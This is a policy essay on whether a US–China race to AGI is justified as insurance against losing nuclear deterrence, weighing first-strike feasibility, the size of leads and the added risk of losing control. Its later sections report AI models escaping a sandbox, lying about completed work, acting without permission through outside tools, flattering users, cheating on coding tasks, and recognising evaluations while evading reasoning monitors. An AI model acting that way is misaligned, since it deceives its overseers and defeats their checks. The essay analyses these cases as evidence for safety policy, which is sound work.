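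Fearon's objection works well against anyone who defends a high p by inventing a new power for AGI whenever an old one is rebutted. It is much weaker against someone who names specific ways deterrence could fail and gives them a modest probability. For example, Amodei's worry about new ways to detect submarines doesn't depend on AI being all-powerful. To answer it, Fearon has to argue that such a feat would be too hard even for superintelligence. Most of his chapter does this, citing limits on what any AI could know, test or predict.

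He also doubts that we can reason about superintelligence at all, and asks how anyone can usefully define something we cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and his co-authors reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, and biological warfare has turned out to be a real danger. They are right that our inability to picture a danger does not make p small, but it does not make p large either. They also make the point to defend taking the risk of losing control seriously, and that risk is a reason not to race.

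Fearon concludes that decisive new weapons are too unlikely to justify an arms race. This already weighs benefits against downsides, although he gives no figures. He adds that he has no considered view on whether AI with its own agency could threaten global security. His comparison therefore leaves out that possible threat, but including it would normally strengthen his conclusion.

### The "suicide region"

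One might hope that a large enough danger would stop the race by itself. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, whose model of a nuclear standoff appeared earlier, reaches the opposite conclusion about AGI. In its main model, two countries each decide whether to deploy AGI first. Deployment costs I. With probability a, the AI does what its builder intended, and the leader wins a prize V while the follower gets nothing. Otherwise the AI ruins both countries, at a cost of X to each. The expected payoffs are

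leader: aV − (1 − a)X − I

follower: −(1 − a)X

The follower suffers the same ruin as the leader, so X cancels out when a country compares the two positions. Going first is better than going second whenever aV is greater than I, however large X is.

If a is 0.8, V is 20, I is 8 and X is 100, the leader can expect to lose 12 and the follower 20. Each would therefore choose to lead, even though deployment leaves the leader worse off than if nobody had built AGI. If ruin is ten times as bad, the leader can expect to lose 192 and the follower 200, so leading is still better by 8. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". It runs from 10 to 35 when X is 100, and from 10 to 260 when X is 1,000. A worse disaster widens the region because deployment brings an expected loss over a wider range of prizes, while the advantage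 of going first stays the same.

The result becomes stronger if each side trusts itself more than its rival. A country that thinks its own AI has a 90 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 80 per cent will believe that going first lowers the risk to everybody. Both sides can believe this about themselves, though at least one of them must be wrong. With X at 100, the belief adds 10 to the advantage of leading, and with X at 1,000 it adds 100. In the insurance formula, such a country has a negative c, because it thinks racing makes lost control less likely.

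The model is seriously weak as support for the insurance argument because it assumes that the follower has no second strike. That amounts to setting p at 1, which is the point in dispute. If the follower's nuclear weapons still worked, it would probably keep its independence and some share of the gains from AGI, and in the model, sharing the prize weakens the motive to go first. If the follower keeps a quarter of the prize in the example above, V has to reach 20 instead of 10 before leading is better, and if it keeps half, no prize is large enough.

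The model also compares leading with letting an equally dangerous rival lead. Going first then adds nothing to the chance of ruin, so c is zero and the size of the disaster does not affect the result. The size matters again if racing makes AI less safe or brings it sooner than safety research can cope with. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model this effect with two countries that choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects risk reduction and produces a riskier AGI. They find that cooperation becomes more stable when the perceived costs exceed the advantage of being first, although the countries may still race. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that adding existential risks to his models could create conditions for cooperation.

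*Strategic Preemption* attributes its disagreement with Abraham and colleagues to timing. They study countries that have yet to decide whether to race, while the players in its model are already racing and assume their rival will accelerate. The two results are therefore compatible. A country that can still influence its rival has reason to care how bad the disaster would be, but one that is sure its rival will deploy tomorrow may not.

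A 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, calculates how large the danger must be for restraint to hold once both sides expect it. If a country builds AI alone, it wins V with probability 1 − d and brings about a disaster costing X with probability d. Waiting while its rival also waits is worth zero. It therefore prefers to wait if dX is greater than (1 − d)V, which is the same as

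d > V / (V + X)

If disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, keeping a mutual halt is better than racing when the chance of disaster is above 10 per cent. If disaster is 99 times as bad, the chance only has to be above 1 per cent. The harm from losing the race does not affect this calculation, because a country cannot lose to a rival that has stopped. The insurance argument therefore gives no reason to break a halt that both sides trust, and a country that broke one would be doing so for the benefits of winning.

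### How racing differs from insurance

Buying fire insurance does not usually make a fire more likely, but racing can make a rival's lead more likely, because it may persuade a rival that was not racing to start. Suppose the rival has a 10 per cent chance of gaining a large lead if left alone, but a 15 per cent chance if both sides speed up. Then r is −0.05, which means that racing raises the risk by 5 percentage points.

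Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rest much of their case on this possibility. After allowing for the dangers of a race and for doubts about how decisive a lead would be, they give each country a score of 3 if neither races and 1 if both do. A country that races alone gets 3, and its rival gets 0. They warn readers to trust the order of these scores more than their size. On the scores alone, racing is as good as restraint if the rival holds back and better if the rival races.

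On these numbers, the case for restraint therefore depends on how the rival reacts. Restraint has the higher expected score if racing raises the chance that the rival races by more than half, say from 40 per cent to over 60, while racing has the higher score if the rival would behave the same way regardless. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if it is certain its opponent will race no matter what, but they consider such certainty unrealistic.

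An insurance policy also pays out reliably when the insured event happens. A country can race and still come second, or come first by too small a lead, since the advantage may go only to a country that is many steps ahead. A rival may steal the leading AI, or copy enough of it to catch up. The winner may also lose control of its AI or fall under the rule of the people who command it. Each of these possibilities lowers r or the value of victory.

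Racing differs from ordinary insurance most importantly in what is given up for protection. Insurance usually costs more than it pays out on average, and people buy it anyway because they would rather lose a small, certain sum than risk losing their house. The main downside of racing is an added chance of other catastrophes. When those are as bad as the one racing guards against, a cautious government has no reason to prefer one to another, and should choose whichever policy makes the total chance of catastrophe smallest. Caution then doesn't justify racing if the added risk is even somewhat larger than the reduction.

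### The quantities in dispute

The best-known disagreement is over p, which Aschenbrenner puts high and Fearon puts low. They also disagree about r, which depends on whether China would keep the same pace if the United States slowed down and whether a small lead would become decisive.

The parties disagree about how much racing adds to the chance of losing control (c) and to the chance of nuclear war (w). People who agree on all four probabilities may still disagree about whether domination by a foreign power (D) is as bad as extinction (C). Finally, they may disagree about whether an AI able to defeat a nuclear force would also be unusually hard to control. If it would, a higher p increases both the expected harm and the expected benefit of racing.

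## How likely AGI is to defeat a second-strike force

No state has ever attempted a disarming first strike, so there are no past cases from which to estimate p, the chance that a large lead in AGI would let a country defeat a rival's nuclear forces. When Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior national security experts for OpenAI's *AI and International Security*, nobody expressed confidence in predicting how AI would change the field. Every estimate of p is a judgement about how hard the attack would be, how quickly AI could make it easier, and how quickly the threatened country could make it harder again.

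### Thousands of steps and no rehearsal

Fearon thinks the danger is too small to justify an arms race, mainly because a disarming first strike would have so many parts. The attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, silos, bombers that might be hidden or in the air, and buried stores of spare weapons. Sensors, missiles and people would have to carry out thousands of tasks as planned. Machines could take over the human tasks, but that would add hardware and software that could fail.

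Suppose a plan has 1,000 steps, each step works 99.9 per cent of the time, and any single failure ruins the plan. If the failures are independent, the plan succeeds only 37 per cent of the time. To raise that to 99 per cent, each step would have to work 99.999 per cent of the time.

Real plans allow more room for error than this calculation does, since an attacker can aim two warheads at one silo. Failures are also not independent. A sensor that could see through seawater might find every submarine at once, making success far more likely than multiplying the separate probabilities would imply. But if the sensor had an undiscovered flaw, it might miss several submarines at once, and the attacker could not discover the flaw by rehearsing. This is why Fearon doubts that AGI could even estimate the chance of success. Simulations would not give a reliable estimate, because they depend on guesses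 about the defender.

He also names things that even superintelligence could not know. If a general chooses between plans by tossing a coin in private, no one can predict the choice before the order goes out. A navy could choose its submarines' patrol routes at random too. Randomness only prevents prediction, though, so it would not help against a sensor that could see a submarine wherever it went.

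Fearon reports a stronger claim by Edward Geist of the RAND Corporation, whose book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) examines AI and nuclear war. Geist argues that sensor fusion, which combines readings from many sensors into a single picture, may be computationally intractable in a disarming first strike. A problem is intractable when the computing it requires grows so fast with its size that no feasible computer could finish. Suppose three sensors each pick up the same ten objects, and the attacker has to work out which readings come from the same object. There are about 13 trillion ways to match the readings, and with 20 objects there are about six trillion trillion trillion.

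Intractability gives less protection than one would expect from those numbers, because a computer can discard most of the combinations as physically absurd and a good approximation is often enough in practice. But an attacker that has to find every submarine needs an unusually good approximation, and decoys make a poor approximation more likely. Winter-Levy agreed that the technical problems are very hard but said he might not go as far as Geist.

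An attacker capable of a first strike might also decide not to launch one. Lalwani imagines someone telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with certainty. The president would have to believe that the system had identified every decoy, and then launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons based on that belief. Winter-Levy adds that the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for a few years and did not use them against the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders thought the public would not tolerate an unprovoked attack.

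### What an attacker would have to find or block

In their 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy and Lalwani described submarines as the hardest part of a nuclear force to find. Seawater blocks radar, only low-frequency sound travels far through it, and increased shipping is adding background noise. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with one another. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors that detect steel hulls, and satellites that scan the surface for wakes. Underwater drones could then follow any submarines detected.

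An attacker would need an enormous number of drones to search even part of the ocean for submarines, and most drones cannot stay out for long or communicate secretly over long distances. The defender can also jam sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable second-strike force for at least the next 20 years.

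Mobile launchers are more exposed because AI is already good at the kind of work needed to find them. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. China parades its launchers through Beijing, which gives a rival pictures for training a recognition system. An attacker can also bombard the whole area where a launcher might be, so it does not need an exact position. Winter-Levy thinks AI could shrink that area by orders of magnitude, which would greatly help an attacker with a limited stock of warheads.

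Countermeasures are often crude. The defender can hang netting over roads, build dummy launchers, move the real ones under cloud or at night, and drive them faster. None of these requires advanced AI, so a country that has lost the race to AGI could still use them.

Missile defence looks less promising for the attacker. Winter-Levy said the United States was discussing spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's. AI might help interceptors tell warheads from decoys, but it would have to learn from missile-test data, which rivals have strong reasons to falsify. A country facing very good missile defences could also deliver its weapons some other way. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, and Fearon says worry about American missile defences seems to have contributed.

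Command systems are the hardest to assess. Some bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, too deep for even a direct nuclear hit to destroy, so knowing where they are does not help the attacker much. Cyberattacks are more worrying, because command networks almost certainly have flaws that AI might find. But an intruder has to keep its access hidden, perhaps for years, and cannot test its malware on the real network without risking discovery. Even Pimpale thinks AI is unlikely to hack warning systems outright, though it might confuse or delay them.

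Silencing a government might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter in which the prime minister may have ordered the commander to retaliate if Britain is destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation automatically if the country's leaders appeared to be dead.

### Pimpale's cost ratio

Pimpale accepts that an attacker would have to do nearly all of this. But he thinks that cost, more than physics, has prevented a disarming first strike, and that AI could lower the cost. He argues that by the mid-2030s AI might do most of the intellectual work of designing and producing military hardware, and so make that hardware about ten times cheaper for the country with the lead.

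His example compares the price of a nuclear missile with the price of intercepting it. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, a country can cancel out $10 million of its rival's spending by adding one missile, so missile defence is a losing strategy. If AI lowers the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, each dollar spent on interceptors cancels out ten dollars' worth of missiles, and the rival cannot restore its deterrent by building more missiles.

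The example requires interceptors to become a hundred times cheaper, but he forecasts a tenfold fall. A tenfold fall would bring an interceptor's price down to $1 million, the same as the missile's. The richer side might still win at those prices, but the weaker side could offset each dollar its rival spent by spending a dollar itself.

Even a tenfold fall in costs is a lot to expect from automating intellectual work. Pimpale finds from the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, that they spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development and 21 or 22 per cent on administration and sales. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent goes on making and launching their products. If AI made all the other work free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold fall, the cost of production would also have to drop by roughly 70 to 80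 per cent.

His partial answer is that many purchased parts are expensive because of the engineering behind them. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to tell which way it is facing, can cost more than $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand. Savings like that could spread through the whole supply chain, but welding, assembly, materials and launches would still cost money.

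The example also assumes that one interceptor is enough to stop one missile. Interceptors in orbit can hit a missile soon after launch, before it releases its decoys, but most will be over the wrong part of the Earth at any given moment. The essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that reliably destroying a single North Korean Hwasong-18 would take more than 1,600 interceptors. Faster modern missiles would require many times more.

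Cheaper interceptors would help an attacker whose first strike had destroyed most of a country's missiles. Suppose 30 missiles survive and are all launched at once from the same region. At 1,600 interceptors per missile, the attacker would need 48,000, which would cost $480 billion at $10 million each. A great power could afford them if the price fell tenfold, bringing the total to $48 billion, or a hundredfold, bringing it to $4.8 billion.

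The threatened country could still respond cheaply by building more missiles. Each additional missile that survived would force the attacker to buy another 1,600 interceptors, for $160 million even at the lowest price. If the first strike destroyed nine out of ten new missiles, the country would have to build ten, for $10 million, to be left with one. On these figures, the attacker would still have to spend 16 times as much as the country to defend against missiles launched together, even after the savings that Pimpale imagines.

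His argument is stronger for sensors, because a network that covers the whole ocean costs about the same however many submarines are in it. He proposes large constellations of radar satellites, which in some conditions can detect the wake of a moving submarine and could also find mobile launchers. Satellites with lasers might detect submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather. Neither kind could follow a submarine continuously, so he would add underwater drones, which do not yet operate well on their own. Cheaper engineering could make the network affordable, but the network is much less certain to find every submarine at the moment of attack.

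### Advantage against countermeasures

Both sides of this dispute can agree on most of the obstacles and still differ over p, because they expect events to move at different speeds. Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress turns into military advantage with how fast threatened countries adapt. If the advantage comes faster, the attacker has a period in which the other side's forces are vulnerable. If adaptation keeps up, threatened countries counter each new threat to their deterrent before anyone can exploit it.

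Since 1945, countries have mostly managed to adapt their nuclear forces to new weapons. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that this is partly because new weapons arrived slowly. If the United States had acquired a full force of modern long-range missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still depended on bombers, it would have been strongly tempted to strike before the Soviets could diversify their forces. The essay warns that AI could produce a jump of that size by compressing years or decades of military research.

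On this view, nuclear weapons mainly delay an attack. An attacker that is unsure of success will wait, and the threatened country can use that time to improve its forces. But it needs capable AI to use the time well, and a nuclear state without any will eventually lose its independence. By this reasoning, the United States probably could not overcome China's deterrent, because China has its own AI industry and could keep improving its forces while the Americans hesitated. Russia and the smaller nuclear powers are in more danger.

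Pruet and colleagues use a thought experiment to illustrate how badly military planning could fall behind. In it, AI has made research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030, so a decade would bring a century of progress. Before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines made its first deployment, submarine detection would be fifty years beyond what planners would have expected at the end of that boat's life. At that rate, Stefanick's 20 years of safety would pass in two. The scenario is not a forecast, and the same AI could also speed up research on hiding submarines if both countries had it.

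Discoveries also have to become working weapons. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mostly on "the assimilation process". Fearon points out that a brilliant weapon design still needs factories, trained forces and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree. These delays hurt the attacker more than the defender, because the attacker needs a complete system that works the first time, while the defender might need only netting and a few hundred dummy trucks.

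The delays matter least when the advantage comes from software alone. Filling the ocean with sensors or putting thousands of interceptors in orbit would give a rival years of warning, but an attacker that gets much better at analysing the images and signals it already collects may, as Winter-Levy notes, give no warning and so no chance to respond. The most plausible way for AI to open a sudden gap in a country's defences is probably by finding its mobile launchers in existing intelligence.

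The best recent evidence on the speed of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, whose staff spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and including models from other companies lowers it to 1.4. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the speed-up to help from AI, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

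The assessment makes it harder to dismiss the feedback loop that Amodei and Aschenbrenner expect, since AI already appears to be speeding up AI research. It is much weaker evidence about nuclear forces. A doubling is far from the explosion that would compress decades of progress into months, and most benchmark tasks have clear answers, unlike tracking a submarine whose crew is trying to deceive you. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence could be interpreted in more than one way. The assessment should raise our estimate of how fast AI will improve, but raise p somewhat less, because it is not evidence of how quickly better AI can be turned into a working weapon.

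No such evidence can rule out a discovery that nobody has thought of, which is a good reason not to set p at zero. Hendrycks and colleagues include "unknown unknowns" among the weapons that superintelligence might produce, and they compare a country with sole possession of it to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. But the Aztecs, unlike a nuclear power, could not retaliate by destroying their attacker's cities.

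### When partial success is enough

A rival might gain a good deal from AI even if it can't disarm its opponent. In an example from the 80,000 Hours interview, a country can fire 300 nuclear weapons in retaliation, and AI allows its rival to stop 295 of them. This falls short of a splendid first strike, and the remaining five weapons could still kill millions of people. But the rival's leaders can now expect their country to survive a nuclear war as a functioning state.

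In Fearon's auction of nuclear risk, this change could matter even if nobody fired a weapon. A government that expects to lose five cities can credibly accept more risk than one that expects to lose everything. Winter-Levy explains that supporters of damage limitation value it partly because an enemy that believes in it will take threats to escalate more seriously. An advantage well short of a disarming strike might therefore force concessions.

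How much the stronger country could force its rival to concede depends on what it is willing to lose, which Winter-Levy calls a political question and not a technological one. An author's reply to a reader of *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests that an authoritarian government would accept more damage for the sake of long-term security than a democracy would. If so, the level of damage that would deter the United States might not deter China.

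Counting damage limitation raises the chance that a lead in AI will weaken deterrence, but much of the increase comes from cases where the losses are smaller. If China could limit the damage to itself, it might get its way over Taiwan. But to govern the United States, it would have to make Americans submit while they could still destroy several Chinese cities, and people fighting for their independence would take very high risks. The insurance argument rests mainly on a permanent loss of independence, so someone who counts damage limitation towards p should also use a lower average value for D, the harm from domination.

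Fearon accepts that AGI might improve an attacker's prospects in this limited way if the other side left its forces unchanged. But he thinks a deliberate attack would still be unlikely, and he expects the threatened country to strengthen its forces in response, which could create new dangers.

### Whose weapons are at risk

Much of the discussion of AI and disarming strikes concerns an American attack on China or Russia. The insurance argument, as Americans make it, depends instead on the risk that China gets AGI first and uses it to defeat the American force. There are several reasons to think that the danger to the United States is smaller than the danger to China or Russia.

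Geography affects how hard submarines are to find. American submarines can sail directly from either coast into tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Soviet submarines had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, and they were noisier. Winter-Levy says that the US Navy was quite good at tracking them for parts of the period from the 1960s to the 1980s, though never good enough for a splendid first strike. Russian and Chinese submarines still tend to stay closer to home, where their own navies can protect them more easily but an enemy has less ocean to search.

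The United States also has no mobile launchers, as Pimpale notes, while China and Russia depend on them for part of their deterrent. A sudden improvement in analysing satellite images would therefore threaten their forces more than America's. The locations of American silos are already known, but an attacker would have to destroy them before the missiles launched, and the United States would still have its submarines.

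China also has fewer weapons to attack with. An attacker that knows only roughly where a submarine is has to bombard a large area of sea. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* puts China's whole arsenal at about 600 warheads, and some of those would have to hit silos and bomber bases in the same few minutes. China could build more warheads, but American intelligence would probably notice an increase of the size needed.

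These advantages could fail. A satellite that could detect submarines anywhere would make the size of the ocean much less important, and a cyberattack on command systems could work without finding the submarines at all. Still, an American judging what racing is worth as insurance should use the probability for American forces. If, for illustration, p is 0.1 for China's deterrent and 0.02 for America's, with r at 0.2 and all losses equal, as in the earlier example, then using the American figure lowers the most added risk that racing could justify from 2 percentage points to 0.4.

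Because of the same difference, China has more reason to fear an American lead than the United States has to fear a Chinese one, which affects how China might respond to a race.

### How large a lead is needed

A few months' lead would be enough if AGI quickly produced an attack that needed no new hardware. Otherwise the attacker would have to build that hardware, and military building programmes take years. The Trump administration estimated that Golden Dome, its planned missile shield, would take three years, an estimate that *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* calls generous. According to Pimpale, the United States will not launch the first satellite of its planned radar constellation until 2028.

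Current leads in AI are much shorter than that. The best Chinese models are often open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained model. Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

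The gap is wider in hacking, which matters more for attacks on command systems. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry for Epoch AI (October 2026), puts the gap at six to seven months for another Chinese model, GLM-5.3. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute, estimated a gap of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. At least by the institute's measure, faster progress at the leading American companies has not yet left open-weight models further behind.

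These comparisons are an imperfect guide to the balance between two countries. Companies on either side may have better models that they have not released, as Raschka points out about companies with closed models. A lead of a given number of months also represents more progress when AI improves faster, so if the rate doubles, a three-month lead represents as much progress as a six-month lead did before.

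Suppose the United States reaches AGI three months before China and immediately starts a three-year programme to build sensors and interceptors. If the lead does not grow, China will have AGI for 33 of those 36 months and can use it to plan countermeasures. With a seven-month lead, China will have AGI for 29 of them. The same applies in reverse if China reaches AGI first.

Faster research alone probably wouldn't let a country with a lead of a few months defeat a second-strike force. If AGI made military research ten times faster, three months would yield two and a half years' worth of results. To match the 20 to 30 years by which Aschenbrenner says the coalition led Iraq in 1991, research would have to go 80 to 120 times faster, and the leader would still have to turn the results into weapons before its rival caught up. That could happen if an intelligence explosion widened the lead or robots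 made construction much faster.

Racing might produce a longer lead, but the record so far is not encouraging. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China, so the United States has received about seven times as much. They also find that the capacity added each quarter doubles every nine months. At that rate, it takes about two years to grow sevenfold. The United States has thus had roughly a two-year advantage in chips, yet its best public models are only months ahead.

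Chips may matter more once AGI exists, because a country with seven times as many chips could run about seven times as many artificial researchers. This is the best reason to think that a short lead in models could become a long lead in weapons. The United States is currently better placed than China to extend a lead in this way, because it has more chips.

If China needed a lead of several years to defeat American nuclear forces, the United States would be safe even in second place if it stayed within a few months of China. So r cannot be greater than the chance that China would gain a lead of several years if the United States did not race. If that chance is 5 per cent and p is 0.1, racing can reduce the risk by at most half a percentage point. People who expect a strong intelligence explosion will think 5 per cent is too low, because a lead of a few months could then be enough.

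Theft could erase a lead of several months in a day, because a country that steals a model's weights gets the finished system without training it. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI companies to guard their weights much more closely, chiefly to keep them from terrorists and other rogue actors, but the same precautions would protect a national lead. A thief would still need chips to run the model at scale, so China could steal America's best system but run far fewer copies of it.

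## The added risk of losing control of AI

Companies would keep building AGI for profit even if no government raced for it, so there is some danger of losing control of AI either way. The insurance calculation includes only c, the part of that danger that racing adds. Even a small c matters, because in the earlier example, where p was 0.1, racing was worthwhile only if it added less than 2 percentage points of risk from lost control and war combined.

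### Why speed could make control harder

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum base their argument on a simple model by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), Carlsmith puts AI systems on a single scale of capability. A developer's capability frontier is the most powerful system it has built or deployed. Its safety range extends up to the most powerful system it could build or deploy safely. The developer avoids disaster by keeping its frontier inside its safety range.

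Safety progress, such as better ways to shape an AI's motives or limit what it can do, extends the range of capabilities a developer can build safely. Risk evaluation lets the developer see how close it is to the limit of that range, and capability restraint is its ability to stop before passing it. Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave where patches of slime release poison gas when touched. Safety research is a heat lamp that melts the slime, evaluation is a weak torch, and restraint is the ability to stand still until the way is clear.

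He admits that the model leaves a lot out. Capability has many dimensions, safety is a matter of probability, and a developer that knows how to build a system safely might still build it carelessly. But the model makes it easier to see what racing would change.

Racing most directly weakens restraint, because a developer that stops might lose the race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that evaluation then loses much of its value. A test may show that a model deceives its users, but this protects nobody if the developer will release the model anyway. The same problem affects audits for hidden goals, forecasts of dangerous abilities, and "AI control", a set of methods for using a system safely even if it is hostile. Most AI control researchers accept that their methods work only up to a certain level of capability, so a developer that relies on them has to be able to stop there.

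A failed test can still help a racing developer if the fault is quick to fix, but testing loses most of its value when a fix would take months.

Racing also leaves less time for safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suppose, for simplicity, that it makes AI develop twice as fast. Each generation of models then lasts half as long before a better one replaces it, so researchers have half as long to study it and use it for safety work. The developer therefore reaches each new level of capability having done less safety research than it would have at the slower pace. Competition would also tempt it to move people and AI systems from safety to capabilities, which would reduce safety research further.

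The argument gives a rough definition of c. Suppose developers will have 24 months to learn how to control some future system if nobody races, and 12 months if somebody does. They will finish in time at either pace if the work takes six months, and at neither if it takes ten years. Racing makes the difference only if the work takes between 12 and 24 months, so c is the probability that it does. If that probability is 15 per cent, c is 15 points.

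Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give no such probability. They note that nobody can have decisive evidence of how hard the problem is before sufficiently capable systems exist, and they conclude that it is unwise to bet that it is easy. I agree, but a very hard problem does not make c large. If controlling superintelligence would take fifty years of research, that would be a strong reason not to build it at all, but little reason to delay it by only a year.

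Some safeguards also take time however good the models are, because legislatures have to debate new laws and institutions have to adapt to them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race would leave less time for this and encourage secrecy, which would make it harder for the public to hold developers to account. Better AI might help people deliberate, but it cannot make a democracy reach agreement as fast as a race might require.

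### Cutting corners under competition

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argues in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues that competition has already made AI companies less careful. By 2025, system cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models, typically described a few days to a few weeks of outside testing. Two years earlier, companies had sometimes held back a finished model for many months.

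Brundage accepts that tests have become shorter partly because companies have become better at testing. But if that explained all of the change, he argues, companies would be fixing more of the known or easily discoverable faults before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, and there were reports that Anthropic's Claude Code was cheating on programming problems. On security, researchers at RAND found that the leading companies were years away from reliably keeping out skilled state hackers, while the companies expected to have extremely capable systems in months or years.

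The two periods compared here differed in more than the level of competition. For example, models that can carry out long programming tasks have more opportunities to cheat than models that only answer questions. The companies' own safety policies provide more direct evidence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each stated that they might relax their safeguards if other developers did so. These clauses show that all three expect a careless competitor to make it harder to be careful, though they do not prove that any company has lowered its standards.

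Brundage's evidence is about companies competing for customers, which they would do even if countries weren't racing. To estimate c, we need to know how much pressure a government would add by trying to beat China. It could add a lot by removing safety rules or setting deadlines. But it might also merge the leading American projects into one, which would end the competition between those companies. The evidence of corner-cutting therefore makes it likely that c is above zero, but isn't enough to estimate its size.

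### Alignment tests and withheld releases in 2026

In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from its sandbox, a closed computing environment for tests, and gained access to outside systems. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) while it strengthened its safeguards. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources to safety.

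Then, in late September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without human help, but it did worse than the previous model in tests of alignment, which measure how closely a model's behaviour matches what people want. Zeff (2026) reports in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was not always honest about what it had and hadn't done. It also continued with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

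The cancellation is good evidence that a company can fail a model in evaluation and hold it back, even in a competitive market. But OpenAI gave up fairly little by stopping. It had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A government that thought a delay of a few months could end its country's independence would find it much harder to stop.

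OpenAI had also built GPT-6.1 Astra before it decided not to sell it. A model can be dangerous before any customer uses it, as the escape from the sandbox showed. The pause in training is therefore better evidence of the restraint needed in Carlsmith's model, although OpenAI still released three models in September.

OpenAI's own account supports the claim that competition makes restraint harder. According to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026), its chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to staff in September about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies. The company later proposed that all developers should have to show that their safeguards work before they pass agreed levels of capability. A summary of that proposal, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), reports that OpenAI described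 its own pause as a competitive disadvantage and argued that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground. OpenAI has an interest in making this argument because it would gain if its rivals slowed down too, but it did accept the disadvantage of pausing, at least for a while.

In the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), OpenAI reported more signs than before that the model knew when it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A model that can recognise a test might behave well only during tests, so a good result is less reassuring than it used to be.

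Racing probably did not cause this, since a model with the same abilities and training might recognise tests just as easily if it had arrived two years later. But researchers would have had two more years to design tests that it could not recognise, so the finding makes extra time more valuable. The finding also limits what we can infer from the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI stopped because the model failed visibly, and the company would have had no reason to stop if the model had concealed the same faults.

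### Whether safety research needs faster progress

Supporters of racing can reply that slowing AI would also slow safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give two reasons to take this seriously. Findings about weak systems may not apply to much stronger ones, so researchers need strong systems to study. Capable AI might also do much of the safety research.

People who work on safety hold this view too. *The Checklist*, an essay from inside Anthropic, states that the company's ability to do safety work depends largely on its access to frontier technology. In *AI for AI safety* (2025), Carlsmith argues that it is crucial to use advanced AI to improve safety research, evaluation and restraint. If they are right, a year spent waiting with today's models may achieve much less for safety than a year with better ones.

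This is a good reason for safety researchers to have the best models, but a weaker reason for those models to arrive quickly. If researchers need 12 months with a certain generation of models, getting it a year early does not help if they have to move on after six months. The argument for faster progress works best if development speeds up, then slows down or stops once the models are good enough to be useful.

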